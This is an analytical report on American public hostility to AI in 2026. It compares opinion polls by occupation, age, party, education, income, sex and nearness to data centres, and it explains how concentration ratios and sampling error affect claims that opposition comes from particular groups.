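# Who is hostile to AI? Public opinion by occupation, education, region and nearness to data centres

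## What would it mean for hostility to AI to be concentrated in a few groups?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can write prose, make pictures, program computers and answer questions in ordinary language. It reached the general public when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Opposition to AI has since grown in the United States, and journalists usually call it the AI backlash. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that people commonly fear AI will take their jobs, raise electricity prices, enrich the already wealthy and damage the environment.

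According to one common account, the backlash against AI comes mainly from people who work in technology and people who live near data centres, while most other Americans are indifferent or content. A data centre is a large building full of computer servers, which store and process data for websites, businesses and, increasingly, AI. AI companies need data centres because training a model and answering its users' queries take enormous amounts of computing.

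The account makes two claims, that tech workers are unusually hostile to AI and that people who live near data centres are too. Either could easily be true without the other. Hostility here means a negative overall judgement, such as that AI is bad for society. Worry alone doesn't count, because a person can worry about a technology and still, on balance, want it.

### Tech workers and neighbours

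Most people who say hostility to AI is concentrated in a few groups point to either opponents of data centres or tech workers, but not both. An exception is Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*, published on the website of a German foundation with trade-union ties. It describes a backlash "first against giant data centers, now with tech workers speaking out" and joining unions. That description doesn't show what the rest of the country thinks.

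Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, saw "a lot of anti-AI sentiment" among developers. He thought much of it was justified, but warned that anyone who concluded from it that AI was useless was risking their career. *My Tech Workers Have Unionized* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of the industry, described workers fed up with layoffs, overwork and AI tools that employers force into their jobs. The technologist Anil Dash gave a milder picture in *The Majority AI View* (2025), writing that very few tech workers believe the hype, but that the mainstream among them is "thoughtful, nuanced and circumspect". He was describing scepticism, which falls well short of hostility. All three accounts are impressions from people immersed in the industry, and none is based on a count.

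Hostility to AI might well be concentrated among tech workers, who meet the tools early. Some of them have also watched employers name AI as the reason for layoffs. In *How AI replaced me*, Uchino-Beach (2026) recalled losing a job at an educational technology company that let 40 people go, about a fifth of its staff. An hour later, the chief executive told the remaining employees that AI would replace those roles, reading from a script written by the AI model Claude. At Meta, a much larger firm, the leadership decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, then changed his mind, but morale stayed low, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, a column that drew on reporting by Reuters.

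Early contact with AI tools could also make tech workers less hostile. Programming is one of the things AI does best, and a developer who finds the tools useful has a reason to like them that a nurse or a bus driver may lack. The claim that tech workers are more hostile than others is therefore plausible but not obvious, and only a comparison with other occupations can settle it.

Neighbours' usual objections to data centres, as Fortune (2026) listed them in August, are higher power bills, water use, noise and strain on local infrastructure. In a survey experiment, researchers at Caltech told some respondents that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 to train an AI model, and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity, roughly what 100,000 homes use in a month. Activists share stories of households whose taps ran dry, including a family next to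 a Meta facility in Newton County, Georgia. Heatmap, an energy news site, cautioned that people overstate the harm to water supplies in some places and understate it in others.

Some of these costs, such as higher power bills and lost tax revenue, affect people who live too far away to hear the noise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, paused new tax breaks for data centres after an independent report put the state's lost revenue at more than $1 billion in a year. Taxpayers across the state share that loss. To the extent that people object to costs of this kind, distance should matter less than the neighbour claim implies.

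In a POLITICO poll published in February 2026, most voters were "blasé" or mildly positive about a data centre in their area. But *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) reports that the AI industry and its foes agree that opinion changes when a project arrives nearby, which is the clearest statement of the neighbour claim. The industry can use this idea to treat opposition as a series of local quarrels, and critics can use it to argue that the calm in national polls will not last. As late as April, Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) described the disputes up to then as local.

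The two sides describe a change over time in one place, not a lasting gap between people who live near data centres and people who live far from them. A proposed data centre may provoke opposition in a town that would have ignored a finished one. People near planned data centres also tend to live in different sorts of places from people near existing ones. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cited figures from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, showing that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

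### The technology, the companies and the buildings

Pollsters who write about "AI backlash" may have asked about the technology, the companies or the data centres. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Strictly, that question measures worry. In a July YouGov poll cited in The McDowell News' *RARE MOMENT OF UNITY*, seven in ten adults thought technology companies had too much power, and fewer than one in five trusted them to manage AI. Gallup (2026) asked how far respondents favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI.

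A person can be hostile on one of these questions and friendly on another. For example, someone may use a chatbot daily but dread having a data centre built nearby. Opinions on these questions can also change at different speeds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026 and found that opposition to a local data centre had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was statistically unchanged, at 39%.

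Other evidence links attitudes to data centres with attitudes to AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The institute concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits and drawbacks but treated a data centre as a stand-in for the AI industry. Gallup's question mentions AI, which encourages some of this association. Even so, when a pollster reports hostility near data centres, a neighbour's objection to the building is weak evidence of an objection to the technology.

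### Two measures of concentration

"Hostility is concentrated among tech workers" can mean either that tech workers are more hostile than other people or that most hostile people are tech workers. These are different quantities, but the familiar account treats them as the same.

The concentration ratio captures how hostile a group is. It is the rate of hostility in the group divided by the rate in the whole population, so a ratio above 1 marks a group more hostile than average. The share of opponents captures how much of the hostility the group supplies: it is the fraction of all hostile people who belong to it. A simple formula connects them:

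share of opponents = concentration ratio × share of population

A group's share of all hostile people equals its share of the population times the ratio of its hostility rate to the overall rate. This is because the number of hostile people in the group is its size times its hostility rate, and the number in the whole population is the population's size times the overall rate.

Take an invented town of 1,000 adults, 400 of them hostile to AI. Fifty adults work in tech, and 40 of those are hostile.

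| | Adults | Hostile | Rate | Share of all hostile adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech workers | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 360 | 38% | 90% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 100% |

The concentration ratio for tech workers is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, which means they are twice as likely to be hostile as people in the town overall. But they make up only 5% of the town, so they account for 2 × 5%, or 10%, of its opponents.

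Even if all 50 tech workers in this town were hostile and the town's total stayed at 400, they would make up only 12.5% of its opponents. In general, a group's share of opponents cannot exceed its share of the population divided by the overall rate of hostility. If 40% of people are hostile, a group must contain more than 20% of the population to supply most of the opponents. If 4% are hostile, a group of just over 2% could do it. The familiar account, in which two small groups supply most of the opponents, is therefore possible only if hostility is rare.

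A much-repeated figure from 2026 shows how easily the two measures are confused. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, and quoted Miquel Vila of the monitoring project Data Center Watch on the opponents elsewhere: "What they oppose is AI". Because the 8% is a share of opponents, it is good evidence that neighbours do not make up most of the opposition. To tell whether neighbours are more hostile than other people, one must also know what fraction of all voters are neighbours.

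The figure also depends on what "near" means. Axios reported, more exactly, that 8% of opponents said they *knew of* a data centre near their home. Far more people live near one when distance is measured on a map. Bove cited a Pew finding that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. Many of them may not know this, and some may not know what to look for. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, reported that roughly a quarter of respondents to POLITICO's poll either did not know what a data centre is or misdescribed its main function.

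### What a sample can show

A poll's reliability depends first on how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a list of postal addresses. Pew's American Trends Panel and the Gallup Panel both work this way. Gallup used its panel for the survey of workers that Fortune (2026) described in April.

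An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Milltown recruited its voters from online panels. Such panels are cheaper, and pollsters weight the answers afterwards, counting some people more and others less until the sample resembles the population. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster measures. Public First, which ran POLITICO's poll, weighted by age, race, gender, geography and education. That list is typical, and it doesn't include how comfortable people are with computers. The omission hardly matters for most subjects, but it might for AI, since people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours.

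A self-selected survey includes only people who choose to answer, so its results cannot be taken to represent a population. Reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, have the same weakness. In *Why office workers are turning against AI*, Merchant (2026) discussed an analysis of Glassdoor reviews in which software engineers' comments on AI leaned positive. This seems to conflict with the tech-worker claim, but engineers who write reviews may differ from those who do not.

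Even a perfect random sample misses the truth by some amount through luck. The margin of error is the usual measure of that amount. For a percentage near 50, where the margin is widest, it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 reflects a convention: in 95 samples out of 100, the result will fall within this distance of the true figure. For a sample of 1,000, the margin comes to 3.1 percentage points. For 60 people it comes to 12.7.

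Published margins of error are often wider than the formula gives, because weighting adds noise. For the 23,717 workers in Gallup's February 2026 survey, the formula gives 0.6 points, but Gallup reported 0.9. Milltown interviewed extra voters in five states with data centre projects, and reported 3 points where the formula gives 1.2. No margin of error covers the risk that volunteers in an opt-in panel differ from everybody else.

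If six in every hundred adults work in tech, which is a generous assumption, a national poll of 1,000 people will include about 60 tech workers. If half of those 60 are hostile to AI, against 40% of the whole sample, the measured concentration ratio is 1.25. But the true rate among tech workers could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%, which means a ratio between about 0.9 and 1.6. The poll therefore can't show whether tech workers are slightly less hostile than average or far more hostile. If only two in every hundred adults work in tech, the poll will include 20 of them, with a margin of error of 22 points. Most national pollsters do not report on tech workers at all because the samples are so small.

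Much larger samples help. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January for its first study of opinion on data centres. On the same generous assumption, a sample that size would include about 510 tech workers, with a margin of error for that group of a little over 4 points. The pollster must still ask people what they do for a living and decide who counts as a tech worker, since a programmer at a hospital has a computing job outside the technology industry and a recruiter at Google has a non-computing job within it.

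## How many Americans are hostile to AI, and is the number growing?

Between four in ten and six in ten American adults judge AI negatively, depending on how the question is worded. The highest and most recent of the main estimates comes from an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, conducted between 9 and 13 October 2026. In that survey, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

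Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared that poll with four others for the website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive answers in all five. He included only probability samples, because opt-in panels can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to its random panel, 3% did. Roser published in mid-November, and the October poll was the newest he included.

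Other pollsters phrase the question differently. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 39% chose more harm than good in May. NBC News (2026) asked registered voters to rate their feelings towards a list of names, including Donald Trump, Iran and "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence". YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about harm and good from AI in people's day-to-day lives.

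| Pollster | Field dates, 2026 | Sample | Negative answer | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults, probability | More harm than good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 Mar | 1,000 registered voters, phone and text | Negative feelings | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| YouGov | 31 Mar–2 Apr | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in | Negative effects on society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
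| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults, probability | More concerned than excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 Mar | 1,397 adults, probability, phone | More harm than good in daily life | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC News | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 adults, probability | Bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

The 18-point gap between the Gallup and ABC News polls is far larger than sampling error could produce in polls of this size. Most of it probably comes from differences in their questions.

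### Where people with mixed views go

People with mixed views take a middle answer if a poll offers one, and otherwise have to pick a side. NBC News asked the same voters both kinds of question. On the feelings question, 27% said they were neutral about AI. Later in the interview, they were asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks or the reverse, with no middle answer offered. On that question, 57% said the risks outweigh the benefits, 34% said the opposite, and only 2% volunteered that it was a little of both. Negative answers were 11 points more common than on the feelings question, and positive answers 8 points more common. The missing middle answer may not account for the whole change, because weighing risks against benefits is not quite the same as reporting a feeling.

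If opinion did not move between May and October, about 33 points of Gallup's "equal" group would have called AI good for society when Ipsos made them choose, and about 18 points would have called it bad. That would mean people with mixed views lean favourable by nearly two to one. The comparison is rough, since it crosses two pollsters and five months, but two YouGov polls point the same way. In a poll for The Economist on 6–9 March, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as the middle answer. 27% chose it, 47% were negative and 16% positive. Three weeks later the middle answer was "neither positive nor negative", and "mostly positive" had become the less demanding "somewhat positive". This time 17% chose the middle answer, and the positive share nearly doubled to 31%, while the negative share hardly moved, at 46%.

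A little over four in ten adults form the hostile core. Another 10 to 15 percent call AI bad when they must choose between good and bad. The size of the favourable group is much less certain. Roser points out that in Pew's poll, people who are concerned outnumber those who are excited by more than five to one. In the October poll, people who call AI bad outnumber those who call it good by about 1.4 to one. Few Americans are excited about AI, but many who wouldn't call themselves excited still think it is good on balance.

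### Worry is more common than disapproval

The largest numbers in the news usually come from questions about worry. In October, 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reports that 70% of the more than 7,000 adults polled in September were more worried than excited about AI. That is 18 points above Pew's figure on a very similar question. Pew's figure would also have been about 70% if half of the people who said they were equally concerned and excited had instead said they were more concerned.

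A September Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can hold both views while approving of AI. The 30% who wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety were closer to opposition. Answers about human survival also depend on the question's wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it, while 33% of respondents to the October Ipsos poll rated the risk of human extinction as high.

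### Bad for society, less often bad for me

Ipsos also asked its October respondents whether AI was good or bad for them personally, and 50% said good and 49% bad. Other polls also found people more negative about AI's effects on society than on themselves. Among YouGov's respondents in the spring, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% a negative impact on themselves. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that half of the voters surveyed in November 2025 called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society.

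One likely reason is that people expect AI to change the country more than their own lives. In YouGov's spring poll, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. People who expect little effect have less reason to feel strongly negative, and the "very negative" share was 24% for society and 11% for their own life.

Quinnipiac's figures do not fit this pattern. Its question is about daily life, yet 55% expected more harm than good in March and 53% did in September. Fox's question has similar wording but produced a much more favourable answer, and no obvious difference between the polls explains why. Estimates of how many Americans think AI is bad for them personally therefore run from 28% to 55%, a wider range than for society. The question about society gives more consistent results and is closer to measuring hostility as an overall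 judgement.

The gap also suggests that some people oppose AI without having a private grievance, such as a lost job or a noisy data centre nearby. If 57% of adults think AI is bad for society and 49% think it is bad for them, at least 8% must think it is bad for society without thinking it is bad for them. The same subtraction on YouGov's figures gives at least 18%.

### Strong feelings are mostly negative

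In the October poll, 17% of adults called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. When asked about the effect on themselves, 15% said extremely bad and 3% extremely good. Nearly a third of those who thought AI was bad for society called it extremely bad, while only about one in twenty of those who thought it was good called it extremely good. YouGov and NBC found a similar imbalance in the "very" negative and "very" positive answers, which were 24% and 8% in YouGov's poll and 22% and 5% in NBC's.

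About a fifth of the public, then, is strongly hostile. NBC's list gives a sense of what that means, because voters rated politicians and institutions on the same scale:

| | Very negative | All negative | All positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 47% | 56% | 38% |
| The Democratic Party | 35% | 52% | 30% |
| AI | 22% | 46% | 26% |

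AI's net rating among voters (the positive share minus the negative share) is −20 points, about the same as the Democratic Party's −22. But far fewer voters strongly dislike AI than the party, and more are neutral about it.

### Is hostility growing?

Pew Research Center has the longest series. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. In 2021 Pew described AI as "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. The later change in wording probably mattered little, since the next reading was almost identical. The December 2022 survey was about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the rise that followed coincided with the months in which most people first heard of chatbots. About ten points of the rise came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, and five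 from people who had been more excited.

Since then the series has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that concern has kept rising only among adults under 30. Polls that ask people for a judgement of AI rather than their feelings about it show more change. RMG Research asks registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America (Napolitan News Service, 2025). YouGov's negative share rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, Axios reported in May. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the change in Quinnipiac's figure since April 2025.

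| Negative answer | 2023 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% (June) | 52% (June 2026) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% (May 2026) |
| Bad for America (Napolitan News Service) | 34% | 28% (July) | 40% (December 2025) |
| Negative view (Axios, citing YouGov) | 34% | | just over 50% (May 2026) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | 44% (April) | 53% (September 2026) |

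Hostility has clearly grown since the middle of 2025. Whether it has grown since 2023 is less certain, because two of the series fell first. Gallup's figure, at 39%, has only returned to its level of three years earlier, after a period of improving attitudes. RMG's fell and then rose above its starting point, and YouGov's rose by about 16 points overall. Pew's question may miss some of the change, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer today even if they had gone from thinking AI a mixed blessing to thinking it harmful.

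The rise may also have paused during 2026. Quinnipiac's figure slipped by two points between March and September, which is no real change. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, is the main evidence that opinion has softened. It found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable on 1–5 October, after 42% and 51% in September. The October result is a tie, so Roser's conclusion that negative views prevail however one asks is slightly too strong. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each month, as national pollsters often do, chance alone could move a percentage by a little over four points between two polls, and the six-point fall in unfavourable views is only just outside that range. September may also have been an unusually bad month. Leading figures in the industry had just called for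 a slowdown, and YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Ipsos recorded its 57% a week after Navigator finished polling.

### More people use AI, and fewer approve of it

Use of AI rose while approval fell. Navigator Research found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly in October, up seven points from December 2025. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February, up from 34% a year earlier, even though the earlier figure included anyone who had ever used it. Estimates differ a good deal between pollsters. In YouGov's spring poll, only 37% used AI tools at least weekly, and 26% never used them.

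Most critics of AI have tried it, though regular users are more positive about it than other people. In the Economist poll in March, 39% of regular users expected AI to have positive effects on society and 26% expected negative effects, while about six in ten of those who had never used it expected negative effects. But regular users were only 22% of adults. Another 43% had used AI without making a habit of it, and 51% of them expected negative effects. When each group's size is multiplied by its rate of negative answers, people who had used AI account for about 59% of all the negative views. Navigator found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI still use it.

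These figures don't show how using AI affects people's opinion of it. Regular users may like AI because they know it well, or they may use it because they already liked it, and a single poll can't separate the two. Growing use doesn't show growing approval either, partly because some use is hardly voluntary. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots at work, some of them presumably because an employer expects it, and six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. People may also find a tool useful and still dislike its effect on the country. In Pew's February survey, three in ten adults said chatbots made them more productive and only 5% said less productive, but 40% expected AI to be bad for society.

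### What half the country rules out

Contrary to the familiar account, hostility to AI is too common for most opponents to be tech workers. In YouGov's spring poll, 7% of adult citizens said they currently worked in the technology industry, which may be an overcount because the panel is opt-in. Even if all of them were among the 46% who expected AI to harm society, they would make up only 15% of that group. Including everyone who had ever worked in the industry, 15% of the sample, raises the maximum to 33%. If all the current tech workers were among the 17% of adults who call AI extremely bad for society, they would still be only 41% of those strongest opponents.

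The share of AI's opponents who live near data centres depends on how "near" is defined. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, and they would make up more than a third of opponents even if their views matched everyone else's. If "near" means something narrower, such as within sight or earshot, the group is small and, like tech workers, can make up only a small share of opponents.

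When YouGov let people tick any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, 47% ticked "concerned", 16% "excited" and 11% "indifferent". These results also seem at odds with the account's description of everybody else as indifferent or content.

Tech workers and people who live near data centres could still be more hostile than average, but only up to a point. Because 46% of the public is hostile, even a group in which everyone is hostile would have a concentration ratio of only 2.2. If 70% of tech workers were hostile, their ratio would be about 1.5, well above the rest of the country, but they would still make up only about one in nine opponents.

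## Which parts of the population are most hostile to AI?

Young adults, Democrats, women and people on low incomes judge AI more harshly than other Americans do. Asian Americans and people with very high incomes judge it least harshly. The gaps between the most and least hostile groups range from 7 to 19 percentage points.

| Trait | Most hostile | Least hostile | Gap | Survey, 2026 | Earlier position |
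|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 30, 65% | 40 and over, 53% | 12 | ABC News, October | Young adults less hostile than average in 2023 |
| Party | Democrats, 63% | Republicans, 47% | 16 | ABC News, October | Republicans more worried in 2023 |
| Sex | Women, 61% | Men, 49% | 12 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 14 in April 2025 |
| Education | No degree, 58% | Four-year degree, 51% | 7 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 12 in April 2025 |
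| Household income | Under $50,000, 60% | Over $200,000, 41% | 19 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 29 in April 2025 |
| Race | White, 43% | Asian, 24% | 19 | Gottfried and colleagues, February | |

The three surveys asked different questions, so the gaps between groups are only roughly comparable. The rankings of hostility by age and by party have reversed since the early 2020s.

### Young adults have changed sides

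Researchers used to find that younger people were more accepting of AI than older people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, lists examples from Britain, Australia and Serbia published between 2018 and 2022. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, describe the pattern as consistent across countries.

Young adults in the United States used to be less hostile to AI than the public as a whole, but are now more hostile. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. In May 2026, 47% did, eight points above the national figure. In the October poll for ABC News, hostility fell with age, from 65% of adults under 30 to 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and over.

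Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 24 points in five years, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned after 2023. The oldest group is still the most worried but not the most hostile. When Gottfried and colleagues asked in February about AI's effect on society, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over.

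Part of that 13-point gap arises because 21% of people aged 65 and over were not sure what AI's effect would be, compared with 8% of the young. Leaving out the unsure, the figures are 52% for the young and 44% for the older group, a gap of 8 points. But uncertainty can't explain the October result, because that poll offered only "good" and "bad" as answers, and the young were still 12 points more negative than people aged 40 and over.

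The Quinnipiac University Poll is an exception. In March it found that 55% of Gen Z (born from 1997 on) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, the same as the national figure and below the 58% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). Young adults stand out more clearly on questions about AI's effect on society.

### How heavy users can be hostile

Young adults also use AI the most. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. In October, 65% of young adults called AI bad for society. If both figures apply to the same population, at least 31% of young adults use chatbots and consider AI bad for society.

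Individuals who use AI more often tend to approve of it more. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,562 adults how often they used AI tools. Of those who used them very often, 17% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 33% of those who used them sometimes, 56% of those who rarely did and 57% of those who never did. A younger group with many heavy users can still be hostile if its members are more negative than older people who use AI as often.

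A rough calculation from the same poll suggests that the generations' opinions of AI differed in 2025 by about as much as their frequency of use would predict. If opinion depended only on how often people used AI, 41% of Gen Z and 49% of baby boomers would have expected more harm than good. The actual figures were 42% and 51%.

Over the next eleven months Gen Z's figure rose 13 points, though young people showed no sign of giving up AI. Familiarity with AI also stopped predicting approval well. In April 2025, 31% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI expected more harm than good, against 51% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the figures were 54% and 61%. Only about one adult in seven feels they know a great deal about AI, but the 23-point rise in that group is too large to be chance.

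The timing suggests that expected job losses may have helped turn young adults against AI, but older groups are about as pessimistic about jobs. Pew Research Center's June survey, which mentioned jobs in its headline, found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a bigger rise than in any other age group. However, 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expect the same, and in Gallup's poll the 45-to-59 group was more pessimistic than the young, by 84% to 75%.

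Other polls give conflicting results on how young people view the outlook for jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, at 81%. CBS News (2026), which surveyed about 2,060 adults with YouGov in May, found that adults under 30 were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 57% against 65% overall. CBS News suggested that young people's greater familiarity with AI might explain this. Fear for jobs may therefore help explain why young people became more hostile to AI, but it does little to explain why they are now more hostile than people in their fifties.

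Young workers are no more worried than other workers about losing their current jobs to AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 26% of employed Gen Z adults worried that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 30% of all workers. These figures exclude young people still looking for a first job, who have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners.

Schooling explains the timing of Gen Z's turn against AI less well. In April 2025, 64% of Gen Z already thought AI would do more harm than good in education, 11 points more than the two generations before them, yet their view of AI in daily life was no worse than anyone else's. By March 2026, Gen Z's figure for education had risen only four points, to 68%, and the older generations had nearly caught up. Gen Z's opinion of AI in general fell sharply over the same year.

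The evidence on social life is mixed. Pew Research Center reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to find. One in five of them turns to chatbots for emotional support, about twice the share among people aged 30 to 49. But Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age in how respondents said chatbots had affected their own relationships. Answers about creativity differed more. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said they hurt it, while only 11% of all adults reported harm. Young people seem to worry mostly about other people's social lives, but many say their own creativity has suffered.

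Young adults' distrust of companies rose sharply over the same period as their hostility to AI. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. It is hard to say that distrust caused the hostility, because someone who has turned against AI will probably also say they distrust the firms that use it.

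### Education and income

Older studies also found that people with more education liked AI better. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites such results from Turkey and Spain. American polls still show the gap, but it may be closing. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 36% of people with a four-year degree and 48% of those without one expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March 2026, the figures were 51% and 58%. Sampling error could shift each gap by about 7 points, so both the narrowing and the remaining gap are uncertain.

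In Quinnipiac's March poll, 86% of graduates were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 77% of people without a degree. Graduates were also more excited about it, by 43% to 31%. They seem to expect both more benefit and more harm from AI.

A raw gap like this can be misleading, because graduates also differ from other people in age, politics, income and use of AI. Researchers can hold one of these traits constant by comparing people who are alike in it. For AI use, they compare graduates who use AI every day with non-graduates who also use it every day, then do the same for occasional users and for people who never use it. If graduates are no more favourable than non-graduates in any of these groups, the difference in use accounts for the gap. Regression, the usual statistical method, does this for several traits at once by fitting an equation in which each trait adds to or subtracts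 from a person's expected score.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a regression of British attitudes to chatbots and similar systems. With regular use, age, sex and political orientation held constant, a higher level of education added 0.18 points to the attitude score. The margin of uncertainty runs from about −2.0 to +2.4 points, so the true effect may well be zero. Being male added 7.35 points. In a second analysis, regular users' odds of being enthusiastic about the technology's benefits (the chance that a person is enthusiastic, divided by the chance that they are not) were 6.8 times those of other people.

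In Britain, the education gap disappears when AI use is held constant. But education would still affect attitudes if a degree leads people into office jobs where they use AI, and using it makes them like it. Holding use constant would hide that effect. In the same British study, again with use held constant, people were 1.65 points more positive about AI for each extra decade of age. Young people's frequent use had been masking some of their scepticism.

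For the United States, the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll allows only the same rough calculation as for the generations. It estimates how many people in each group would have expected more harm than good if their views depended only on how often they used AI.

| | Expected from use alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree | 43% | 36% |
| No four-year degree | 45% | 48% |
| Income over $200,000 | 35% | 30% |
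| Income under $50,000 | 48% | 59% |
| Men | 44% | 37% |
| Women | 45% | 51% |

AI use accounts for about 2 points of the 12-point gap between American graduates and other Americans. Unlike the British regression, this calculation doesn't control for age or politics, so it can't show whether the gap would remain after adjusting for them. Income is another possible explanation, since graduates earn more and the gap between income groups was wider, at 29 points. AI use explains 13 of those points.

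The income gap has since narrowed from 29 points to 19, entirely because better-off people became more hostile to AI. The share expecting more harm than good rose from 59% to 60% among households earning less than $50,000 a year, and from 37% to 55% among those earning $100,000 to $200,000. On this measure, most of the past year's growth in hostility came from people with middle and high incomes.

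### Sex and race

Women are more negative about AI than men on almost every question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to harm society, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive effect. The widest gap in Quinnipiac's March poll was on health care, where 53% of women and 36% of men expected AI to do more harm than good.

Differences in chatbot use explain little of the gap between men's and women's views of AI. Two years ago men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February the figures were 50% and 47%, but women's views had not caught up with men's. In the April 2025 calculation, use accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point gap between the sexes. In the British regression, men remained more favourable to AI with use, age, education and politics held constant.

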